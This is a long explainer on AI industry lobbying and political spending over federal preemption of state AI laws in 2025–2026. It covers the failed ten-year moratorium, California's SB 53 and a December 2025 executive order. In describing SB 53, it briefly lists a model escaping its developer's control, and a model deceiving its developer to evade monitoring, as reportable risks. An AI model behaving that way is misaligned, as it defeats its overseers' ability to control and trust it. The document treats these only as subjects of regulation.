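# AI industry lobbying and election spending on federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025–2026

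## State AI laws, federal preemption and the channels of political money

Federal preemption of state AI laws occurs when a national law overrides the rules US states have made for artificial intelligence. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies, their investors and their executives spent heavily on lobbying and elections to influence whether it would happen. Most of the money went to support preemption through a single federal rule, though some went to support keeping state laws in force until Congress passes a strong federal one. By July 2026, Republicans in Congress had tried several times to preempt state AI laws and failed each time, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026).

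Supporters of preemption mainly argue that a patchwork of differing state laws makes compliance too costly, so the country needs one national rule. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, a Republican, told CNBC that state laws are "hurting innovation". Opponents answer that states can try out rules while the technology is still changing, and that Congress has offered little to replace the laws it would remove.

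### How federal law displaces state law

Federal law can preempt state law because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides preemption into two kinds. Preemption is express when Congress writes into a statute which state laws it overrides, and implied when a court infers that intent from the statute's structure and purpose. Courts infer field preemption when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to add rules of their own, as in nuclear safety. They infer conflict preemption when it is impossible to obey both laws or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. Because AI has no pervasive federal scheme from which courts could infer much, the fight in Congress has been over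 express clauses.

The wording of an express preemption clause can decide which state laws survive. The federal meat inspection statute bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own, and in 2012 the Supreme Court held that this preempted a set of California slaughterhouse rules, even though slaughterhouses could have followed both sets. Under other statutes with the same phrase, the Court has let states keep rules that match the federal ones and has let injured people sue under them. Congress can also add a savings clause, which lists kinds of state law that survive. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers over health and safety, but Adkins and colleagues describe the Supreme Court's use of this presumption as inconsistent, and lower courts disagree on whether it still applies to express clauses. In March 2026 the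 White House added to the uncertainty by proposing to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", a phrase that, as Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* points out, has no established meaning in preemption law.

A federal rule can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. ChangeLab Solutions, a nonprofit that works on public health law, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, since states may allow less pollution than the federal standard does but not more. The federal law on labeling genetically modified food set a ceiling. President Obama signed it less than a month after Vermont's labeling requirement took effect, and it barred such state rules and replaced them with a far weaker federal standard. A company that calls for "one national standard" could therefore be asking for more protection than the states now provide or for much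 less.

A moratorium bars states from passing or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, with or without a federal rule in their place. The best-known attempt was a ten-year ban, with no federal rule, that the Senate struck from a budget bill on July 1, 2025. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, treats that vote as a clear rejection. The lack of a federal rule was unusual. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, looked back over a century of new technologies and found that Congress does not typically override state law without supplying a federal replacement.

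There is a constitutional reason for this as well as habit. Congress may regulate people and companies, but it may not order state legislatures to pass laws or refrain from passing them. Lawyers call such an order commandeering. In 2018 the Supreme Court used this rule to strike down a federal statute that stopped states from authorizing sports betting, and it held that a law counts as preemption only if it regulates private actors. According to an article in Just Security, the AI moratorium plainly failed this test because nothing in its text regulated private conduct. No court has had to decide this, because the moratorium never became law.

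The moratorium's defenders have a partial precedent in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, in which Congress barred state laws on airline rates, routes and services while cutting back its own regulation of the same things. In *AI Federalism*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) accepts that removing rules at both levels can be good policy, but he objects to the moratorium's scope. The 1978 act left in place state laws on airport zoning, damaged luggage and pilot licensing, whereas the moratorium would have reached almost every state law aimed specifically at AI. He also grants the best argument on the other side, that early regulation can lock an industry into a bad framework that later lawmakers find hard to undo.

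### What the state laws require

Most state AI law concerns particular uses of the technology. New York University's Center on Tech Policy, cited by Fu and Phillips-Robins, counted 107 AI laws passed by 41 states in 2024. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery. Seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required advertisers to disclose it. Many of the remaining laws set up study bodies or funded research. Only Colorado went much further, passing an act that required developers to document their systems, assess them for bias and take reasonable care against discrimination in areas such as housing, employment and health care. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas narrowed its own considerably before passing it.

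The patchwork argument looked weak on those numbers in September 2025, when the Carnegie study appeared. The many state laws seldom conflicted, and few applied to model training. The argument is stronger for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because they sell the same model in every state and cannot sensibly train one for California and another for Texas. Fu and Phillips-Robins found the case for federal regulation strongest for these developers, though they saw conflicting rules as a plausible threat that had not yet materialized.

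They also describe how this kind of pressure has worked before. Carmakers opposed California's limits on vehicle emissions in the early 1960s. Once the limits were in force, the companies argued that California was a special case and that other states didn't need to follow. The industry called for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own limits. In 1967 Congress replaced state emissions rules with federal ones but let California seek a waiver.

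California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the template for state laws on frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but does not let the state block a model. The law firm DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025).

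The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of the law's duties fall on *large* frontier developers, whose revenues, combined with those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

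Those duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
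- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", its plan for assessing and reducing these risks. The plan must cover, among other things, the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the risks from using models inside the company. The developer must review the plan every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. With each new frontier model, every frontier developer must publish a report of basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe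 and justify the redactions.

Developers must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control of a model that injures someone, and a model deceiving its own developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their risk assessments for internal use, by default every three months. The incident reports and these summaries are not public, but from 2027 the public gets a yearly anonymized digest of the incidents. The act also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, and it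 requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can seek them, and only from large frontier developers. The maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and it is trivial for the biggest developers. Each company writes its own safety framework, so a vague one is hard to breach. But the attorney general can seek a penalty if a company fails to follow its framework or makes materially false statements about it. Before SB 53, such frameworks were voluntary.

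Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, it would have required developers to meet certain duties before they began training models that cost at least $100 million in computing power. New York's RAISE Act ended up closer to SB 53 after the governor pressed lawmakers to weaken it.

The effect on SB 53 would depend on the kind of preemption Congress chose. Under a federal floor, California could keep the act and add to it. Under a ceiling, companies covered by SB 53 would publish whatever the federal statute required, which might be more or less than they publish now. Under a moratorium without a federal rule, they would go back to publishing what they liked. Bullock suggests closely matching the state laws Congress preempts to the federal rules it enacts. For example, a federal statute with transparency duties and whistleblower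 protections for frontier developers could displace the corresponding parts of SB 53 and leave state laws on self-driving cars alone.

California's SB 53 anticipates federal regulation by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own. The act also bars the state's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, a restriction similar to the one the industry wants Congress to place on the states.

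### Three channels for political money

The main legal channels for spending on federal preemption are lobbying, super PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits. Disclosure rules differ so much between them that the most visible spending is not necessarily the largest.

Lobbying means paying people to influence officials directly. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter, and an organization with its own lobbyists must register once it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A company may spend unlimited amounts of its own money on lobbying. The Government Accountability Office's latest yearly audit, *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), lists what the quarterly reports must contain: the client, the individual lobbyists, the issue areas, the chambers of Congress and federal agencies lobbied, and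 the income or expenses. Lobbyists also report certain political contributions twice a year.

The totals in federal lobbying reports are fairly reliable. GAO estimates that lobbyists could document the income or expenses in 94 percent of quarterly reports. However, a company reports one sum for the quarter, not a sum for each bill, and need not disclose which side of a bill it took. An AI developer's total may therefore include work on chip exports or taxes along with preemption, and nobody outside the company can separate the amounts. The federal reports do not cover lobbying of state legislatures.

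Federal election law bars corporations from giving their own funds to federal candidates. A corporation may set up an ordinary political action committee (PAC), but the money for contributions must come from people such as its shareholders and managers, who may each give up to $5,000 a year. The PAC may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. These limits don't apply to super PACs, which give nothing to candidates and instead make independent expenditures, meaning they spend money for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) traces super PACs to two 2010 court rulings. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend their own funds on independent expenditures. In *SpeechNow*, a federal appeals court removed the limits on contributions to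 groups that make only independent expenditures.

Individuals, corporations, unions and other political committees may give unlimited amounts to a super PAC, but foreign nationals and federal contractors may not give at all. The contractor ban matters for AI developers that sell to the government, but it does not stop their executives from giving their own money, which is one reason to distinguish company gifts from personal ones. If a super PAC coordinates an advertisement with a campaign, the law treats the cost as a contribution to the candidate, which super PACs may not make.

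Super PACs file regular public reports with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that name their donors. But a donor may itself be an organization, and the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the original source of the money does not necessarily appear in these reports. By October 2026 the FEC was down to two members and could not enforce campaign finance law, according to CBS News' *the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026).

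The least visible channel is the 501(c)(4), a nonprofit "social welfare" organization named for a section of the tax code. Such a group may lobby without limit and may also campaign in elections, so long as campaigning is not its primary activity (Chung 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). Individuals and companies can give it any amount. The group files a public tax return that covers its political activity, but its donors' identities generally stay private unless the donors choose to reveal them. A 501(c)(4) can also give money to a super PAC, which then names the nonprofit in its report, not the people who funded it.

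### The 2023 warning and the money that followed

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the chief executives of three leading frontier developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement is the best-known example of a catastrophe warning, a public statement by a company's leader that advanced AI could kill very many people or escape human control.

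Since then, much of the AI industry's political money has gone to stopping states from writing their own rules. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants one national framework, reported raising $125 million by the end of 2025. CNBC lists among its donors the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI search company Perplexity and several individuals, including OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Public First Action, a nonprofit with its own PACs, has fought attempts to preempt state laws and announced that it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026. Anthropic gave $20 million of that total. The group may use Anthropic's donation to educate the public about AI policy but not for political purposes.

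If the people who run these companies believe the warning, they should be willing to accept at least mild rules aimed at the danger they described, such as SB 53. Yet a lot of money from the same industry has gone toward opposing state rules. One reason may be that the signers and the donors are often different people. Another may be that someone who fears a catastrophe can sincerely prefer one federal law to fifty state laws. Leading the Future itself supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act. Spending money to remove state rules when no federal rule is ready to replace them is harder to reconcile with the warning.

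Economists distinguish between cheap talk and costly signals. Cheap talk is a statement that speakers can make at no loss to themselves, whether or not they are sincere. A costly signal is an act that is harder or less attractive for an insincere speaker, such as a used-car dealer's offer of a long warranty that will ruin him if the cars are bad.

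## The ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped every state from enforcing its AI laws for ten years. The clause set no federal rules and made no exception for state laws on catastrophic risk. Two years earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Senate removed the clause on July 1.

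The idea of a moratorium was about a year old. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon, proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024, according to Obsolete's newsletter article *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. That December, a bipartisan House task force on AI suggested combining preemption with a strong federal standard. Its Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte of California, said in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing." By May he was defending a clause that would preempt state AI laws without a federal standard to replace them.

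### What the House clause banned

The Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee published a first draft of the moratorium on May 11 (IAPP, *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*). The committee approved the bill on May 14 by 29 votes to 24, along party lines (National Law Review, 2025). Before the floor vote, Republicans limited the moratorium to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted criminal penalties. A committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes were meant to protect enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material (*Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*). The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

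The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), written by opponents of the clause, reproduces the text as the House passed it. Under that text, states and localities could not enforce any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, though states could still pass such laws. The text defined an automated decision system as any process that uses machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation that materially influences or replaces a human decision, which would seem to include an ordinary credit score.

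The moratorium clearly exempted any state provision that carried a criminal penalty, and laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed up permits and similar procedures.

It was much less clear whether the moratorium would block general laws, such as a ban on deceptive business practices. The clause allowed requirements that applied equally to AI and comparable non-AI systems. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* says general consumer protection law could therefore still apply, and Obernolte told a House hearing the same. But the clause joined its conditions with "and", so read literally, it exempted only laws that both promoted AI and treated it like other technology. Few consumer protection laws would do both, so a state would have had to argue that its general law did not regulate AI at all.

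Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, circulated a summary of the laws at risk. *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025) lists Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, California's requirement that developers disclose their training data, local bans on rent-setting algorithms, and the right of consumers in 17 states to opt out of automated profiling. Prosecutors could still have brought criminal cases over sexually explicit deepfakes, but victims could not have sued under state laws written for them.

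The clause would also have covered future laws. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both passed after the House vote, and neither state could have imposed civil penalties under its act before mid-2035.

### Rebuilding the ban around broadband money

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, where they held 53 seats. Most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Byrd Rule bars provisions from reconciliation bills if they do not affect the budget, or if their effect on it is merely incidental to some other policy. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions comply, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

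The House clause looked certain to fail this test. It sat beside a $500 million appropriation for the Commerce Department to modernize its computer systems, but the ban did not depend on that money. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on a federal grant. His draft of June 5 attached it to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet access. The Commerce Department could take BEAD money back from states that regulated AI companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025). The bill would also add $500 million to the fund. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explains that the link to federal spending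 helped the ban win a favorable ruling, which came on June 21. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who was lobbying against the clause for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told Obsolete he was "shocked".

How much money a state would lose by refusing the ban was in dispute until the end. Cruz's office described an "optional $500 million state AI program" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* on June 25, and by then Republicans were calling the ban a "temporary pause". *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), an analysis of the same draft by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, concluded that billions in broadband funds could be at risk, because the condition applied to money made available under "this section", meaning the statute that set up the entire BEAD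 program. The draft also required every state to certify in its regular BEAD reports that it was complying with the pause, whether or not it wanted any of the new money. The think tank opposed the ban, but the parliamentarian also had doubts about the draft. She reopened the question on June 26, and Republicans rewrote the text on June 27.

Under the rewrite, a state risked its share of the old fund only if it took some of the new money. The parliamentarian approved the clause a second time, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* announced. But Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that Cantwell still insisted on June 30 that all $42.45 billion was at stake.

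Poor and rural states, many of them Republican, would have been most tempted by such an offer. Obsolete calculated that Montana's BEAD allocation equaled 22 percent of its state budget, while New York's, a similar sum, equaled 0.3 percent. California and New York, whose regulations the ban's supporters most wanted to stop, could have turned the money down.

*Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), by two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, identifies another problem with calling the ban a grant condition. The bill prohibited states that took the broadband money from enforcing their AI laws, but it did not make losing the grant the only penalty. Courts had let private companies sue under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act, so an AI company could probably have asked a federal judge to block a participating state's law, or used the moratorium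 as a defense when the state sued it.

### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the moratorium from the start. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, and she had worked for years on children's safety online. On June 29 she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and let states keep enforcing several kinds of law, including those on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness.

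A law on the list survived only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argued within hours that this condition would probably defeat the exemptions Blackburn had asked for. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, and AI companies bear nearly all of its cost, so its burden on AI is disproportionate more or less by design. They also noted that a comma separates the phrase about burdens from the list before it, which suggests that the phrase limits every item on the list and not just the last one, common law.

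The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* disagreed, saying the new text only named more examples of general laws that were already exempt. Nobody can know how judges would have ruled, but the text did not give a senator who wanted certainty for the ELVIS Act that certainty. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, thought the new text was worse than the original in one respect, because even common-law claims such as negligence might now have to pass the burden test when they involved AI.

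### Which companies asked for it

The industry had been asking for preemption since early 2025, when the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan. Obsolete compared the companies' submissions and found that several wanted state laws overridden, usually in exchange for a national framework, but few asked for the ten-year moratorium the House passed. Once the moratorium was in the bill, most large companies left the public argument to their trade associations. Chip Pickering, who heads the association INCOMPAS, lobbied for the ban on behalf of members including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, which cited the Financial Times. None of the four would comment on the lobbying, according to AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon, and more want 10-year ban on states regulating AI*.

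| Company | In its own name | Through an association |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked for preemption with a voluntary federal framework; Sam Altman warned about 50 sets of rules | Member of TechNet |
| Meta | Asked for preemption of state laws that conflict with the administration's agenda | Member of INCOMPAS and TechNet |
| Google | Asked for preemption and a national framework for frontier models | Member of INCOMPAS and TechNet |
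| Amazon | Complained of a patchwork but did not ask for preemption | Member of INCOMPAS and TechNet |
| Microsoft | Did not mention preemption in its submission; a vice president later warned about conflicting state laws | Member of INCOMPAS |
| Anthropic | Did not mention preemption in its submission; opposed the moratorium | Member of TechNet |

In its submission to the White House, TechNet had suggested a moratorium on state laws "related specifically to the development of frontier AI models" until national standards were in place. This request was narrower than the House clause and would have left rules on chatbots or rent-setting alone. It targeted the laws most closely related to the danger the executives had described in 2023. When Cruz and Blackburn announced their deal, TechNet's president, Linda Moore, praised Congress's "great progress" on AI and said she looked forward to working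 with it, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*.

Anthropic belonged to TechNet throughout, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticized the moratorium in a newspaper op-ed. Membership alone is therefore poor evidence of what a company wants, although the other companies could also have disagreed publicly with the association and did not.

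Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the moratorium a top priority for Microsoft and Meta. Its *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) quoted Fred Humphries, Microsoft's head of US government affairs, warning against "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security", but his quoted remarks did not endorse the ten-year ban. American Edge, a lobbying group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, said it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements for the moratorium.

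Investors supported the clause more openly. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, shared posts in favor of it, and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, called it "absolutely critical". An anonymous lobbyist told Obsolete that the ban came from Andreessen Horowitz rather than the big technology companies, which all wanted it but feared that asking for so much would look greedy. One unnamed source can't establish what each company wanted, but the account fits the public record, in which the largest companies said little under their own names.

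David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the moratorium the "correct small government position". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would have enforced the funding condition, said the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws". Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, also spoke in favor of a national standard, though his office said it had "not been involved" in conversations about the bill.

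Lobbying disclosures for April to June 2025 show that Anthropic, which opposed the moratorium, spent more on lobbying than OpenAI, which wanted preemption. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) reported that Anthropic spent $910,000, up from $360,000 in the previous quarter, and listed the budget bill's AI provisions among its lobbying subjects. Andreessen Horowitz spent $790,000 and OpenAI's for-profit company $620,000. Each sum covers everything the company lobbied on, so Anthropic's increase could be due as much to lobbying on chip exports as on the moratorium.

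### The patchwork argument and the first replies

Supporters of the moratorium could point to the growing number of state AI bills. Tene (2025), in *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*, put the number before state legislatures at more than 1,000. A company that serves the whole country has to read each law that passes, decide whether it applies and prove that it has complied. Altman told Cruz at a Senate hearing in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI would comply with 50 sets of rules.

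The argument about compliance costs was stronger for companies that, unlike OpenAI, can't afford lawyers. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, said that complying with many states' rules on a "paper-thin budget" had become a complete barrier to entry. The US Chamber of Commerce made the same point about small businesses.

Obernolte told a House hearing that state legislators "feel a creative ownership over their frameworks" and that their resistance had helped to kill a federal privacy law the year before. By this reasoning, a pause would have to come before a national law, because every new state law gives more people a reason to oppose a national one. Supporters also said that the United States was in a race with China and could lose if companies had to spend their time on 50 compliance programs.

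The number of bills overstates the burden, since most never become law. The law firm Mintz (2025) counted far fewer bills, 260 in 40 states in the first half of the year, of which only 22 had passed. Counts of the laws already in force ranged from nearly 100, in Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, to at least 200, in an analysis by the consumer group Public Citizen that included rules on self-driving vehicles. This range is a sign of how hard it was to tell which laws the ban would have reached.

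Opponents of the moratorium also denied that state AI laws conflicted. Obsolete asked supporters for two that required incompatible things. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank that favored the moratorium, replied that state legislation contained 57 definitions of AI. However, a company can satisfy all 57 at once. Colorado's AI act, which requires companies to keep hiring data, seems to conflict with California's privacy law, which lets people have their data deleted, but the California law exempts data that another law requires a company to keep.

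This reply is valid but incomplete. If laws differ without conflicting, companies can obey the strictest one everywhere, as Obsolete says they typically do. That also costs money, and it means that California in effect writes rules for Texas, which is what many conservatives disliked. Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on what the law protects against. SB 53 probably wouldn't give a startup much trouble, because it falls mainly on the largest developers.

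China regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and in June 2025 Chinese companies disabled their chatbots' image recognition during the national college entrance exams. Chinese developers had still been catching up with American ones, which counted against the argument that state AI laws would make the United States fall behind China.

The best objection to the moratorium was that it would not have replaced the patchwork of state laws with anything. A business that wants one rule instead of 50 has a reason to support a federal law, but the budget bill offered no such rule. Merkley (2025), an Oregon Democrat, complained in the Senate floor speech *AI Civil Rights Act* that House Republicans had banned state regulation "rather than proposing any plan" of their own.

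Supporters said a pause would give Congress time to write national standards, but TIME's *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* noted that Congress had not passed significant new technology rules in decades. A ban would also have removed the kind of state pressure that once led carmakers to accept federal emissions standards, since AI companies free of state rules until 2035 would have had little reason to want federal ones. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 1047, said that the companies telling states to leave regulation to Congress were often the same ones "making it impossible for Congress".

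Differing state laws cost companies money, especially small ones. That is a reason to want a single federal statute, but not a ten-year moratorium on state laws without one.

### How the support collapsed

Opposition to the moratorium was unusually broad. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, counted 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states among the opponents. Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, also opposed it, as did unions, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

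Democrats had too few votes to remove the clause on their own, so they needed Republican support. Many Republicans distrusted the big technology companies, which they accused of suppressing conservative speech during the pandemic, and others objected to the federal government overruling the states. The Associated Press' *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban* (2025) reports that the activist Mike Davis denounced "AI amnesty" on Steve Bannon's podcast and texted Trump to urge him to stay neutral. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, also opposed the moratorium.

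With every Democrat against them, Republican leaders could lose only three of their own senators, and at least four expressed reservations to Bloomberg in the last week of June. The House had passed the bill by a single vote, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she would vote against the final version if the moratorium was still in it. Trump wanted to sign his tax cuts by July 4, and the moratorium was putting them at risk.

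The compromise lasted about a day. On the evening of June 30, Blackburn abandoned it, citing "problems with the language", and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. Cruz said on the floor that the deal "would have passed easily" and blamed "outside interests", according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025). He then voted for Blackburn's amendment, which the Senate adopted by 99 votes to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1 (Senate Press Gallery, 2025).

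That margin is a poor measure of how many senators liked the moratorium. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, the clause was going to lose, and voting to keep it would only have brought a senator criticism from governors and parents. Cruz admitted that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", a remark reported by The Hill and quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media and an opponent of the ban, said it had looked as if it might survive just hours earlier. The one senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, later voted against the entire budget bill.

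Some senators who voted to strike the clause were still open to federal preemption. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who voted to strike it, had told Fortune (2025) in May that "you can't have a patchwork of 50 states". Blackburn objected to the order of events. She said in May that Congress could not call for a moratorium "until we pass something that is federally preemptive", which leaves room for a federal law that overrides the states. Republican leaders could not hold their party together behind a ban on state AI laws with no federal rule to replace them, even with the support of the White House's advisers and much of the industry.

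Trump signed the budget bill on July 4 without the moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the loss of Republican support might deter lawmakers from trying again soon. Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House committee that wrote the moratorium, promised to keep working on preemption, and by late August OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

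## The December 2025 executive order and the lawsuits against state laws

After the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium in July 2025, supporters of preemption turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. Members often attach unrelated measures to this bill because Congress passes one every year. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November 19, Republicans were again circulating language that would stop states from enforcing their AI laws.

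Unlike the summer's budget bill, the defense bill was not subject to the Byrd Rule, so Republicans did not have to present the ban as a budget measure. But senators can filibuster a defense bill, so the ban would have needed Democratic votes, and no Democrat had voted to keep the moratorium in July. The attempt failed after 36 state attorneys general objected, according to *Trump Orders DOJ to Sue States Over AI Laws, Threatens Federal Funding*, an article by the technology vendor Introl.

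The White House was already working on an alternative. On the day of Quinlan's report, the AI news site Transformer posted a leaked draft of an executive order. The draft would deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, Broadband Breakfast (2025) reported. Senator Cruz had tried to do much the same through the budget bill in June, but the order would not need a vote in Congress. President Trump signed the final version on December 11.

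### What the order contains

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), commits the United States to keeping its lead in AI through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". It objects to state laws on three grounds: that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; that some laws make companies build "ideological bias" into their models; and that others regulate conduct outside the state's borders. The only law it names is Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which it says "may even force AI models to produce false results".

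The order assigns six main tasks. Most were due by March 11, 2026, and only the Justice Department met its deadline.

| Task | Due | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: a task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Began work on January 9; joined a suit against Colorado on April 24 |
| Commerce Department: a list of "onerous" state laws | March 11 | No list as of June 22 |
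| Commerce Department: conditions on broadband grants | March 11 | Postponement on March 6; no conditions as of June 22 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): a statement on which state laws federal consumer law preempts | March 11 | Proposal on July 1; public comment until July 31 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): a proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce's list | Not under way as of June 22, for want of a list |
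| White House advisers: a proposal for a federal law | No deadline | Framework sent to Congress in March |

The order also requires every agency to consider whether it can withhold other discretionary grants from states that pass or enforce AI laws the administration opposes.

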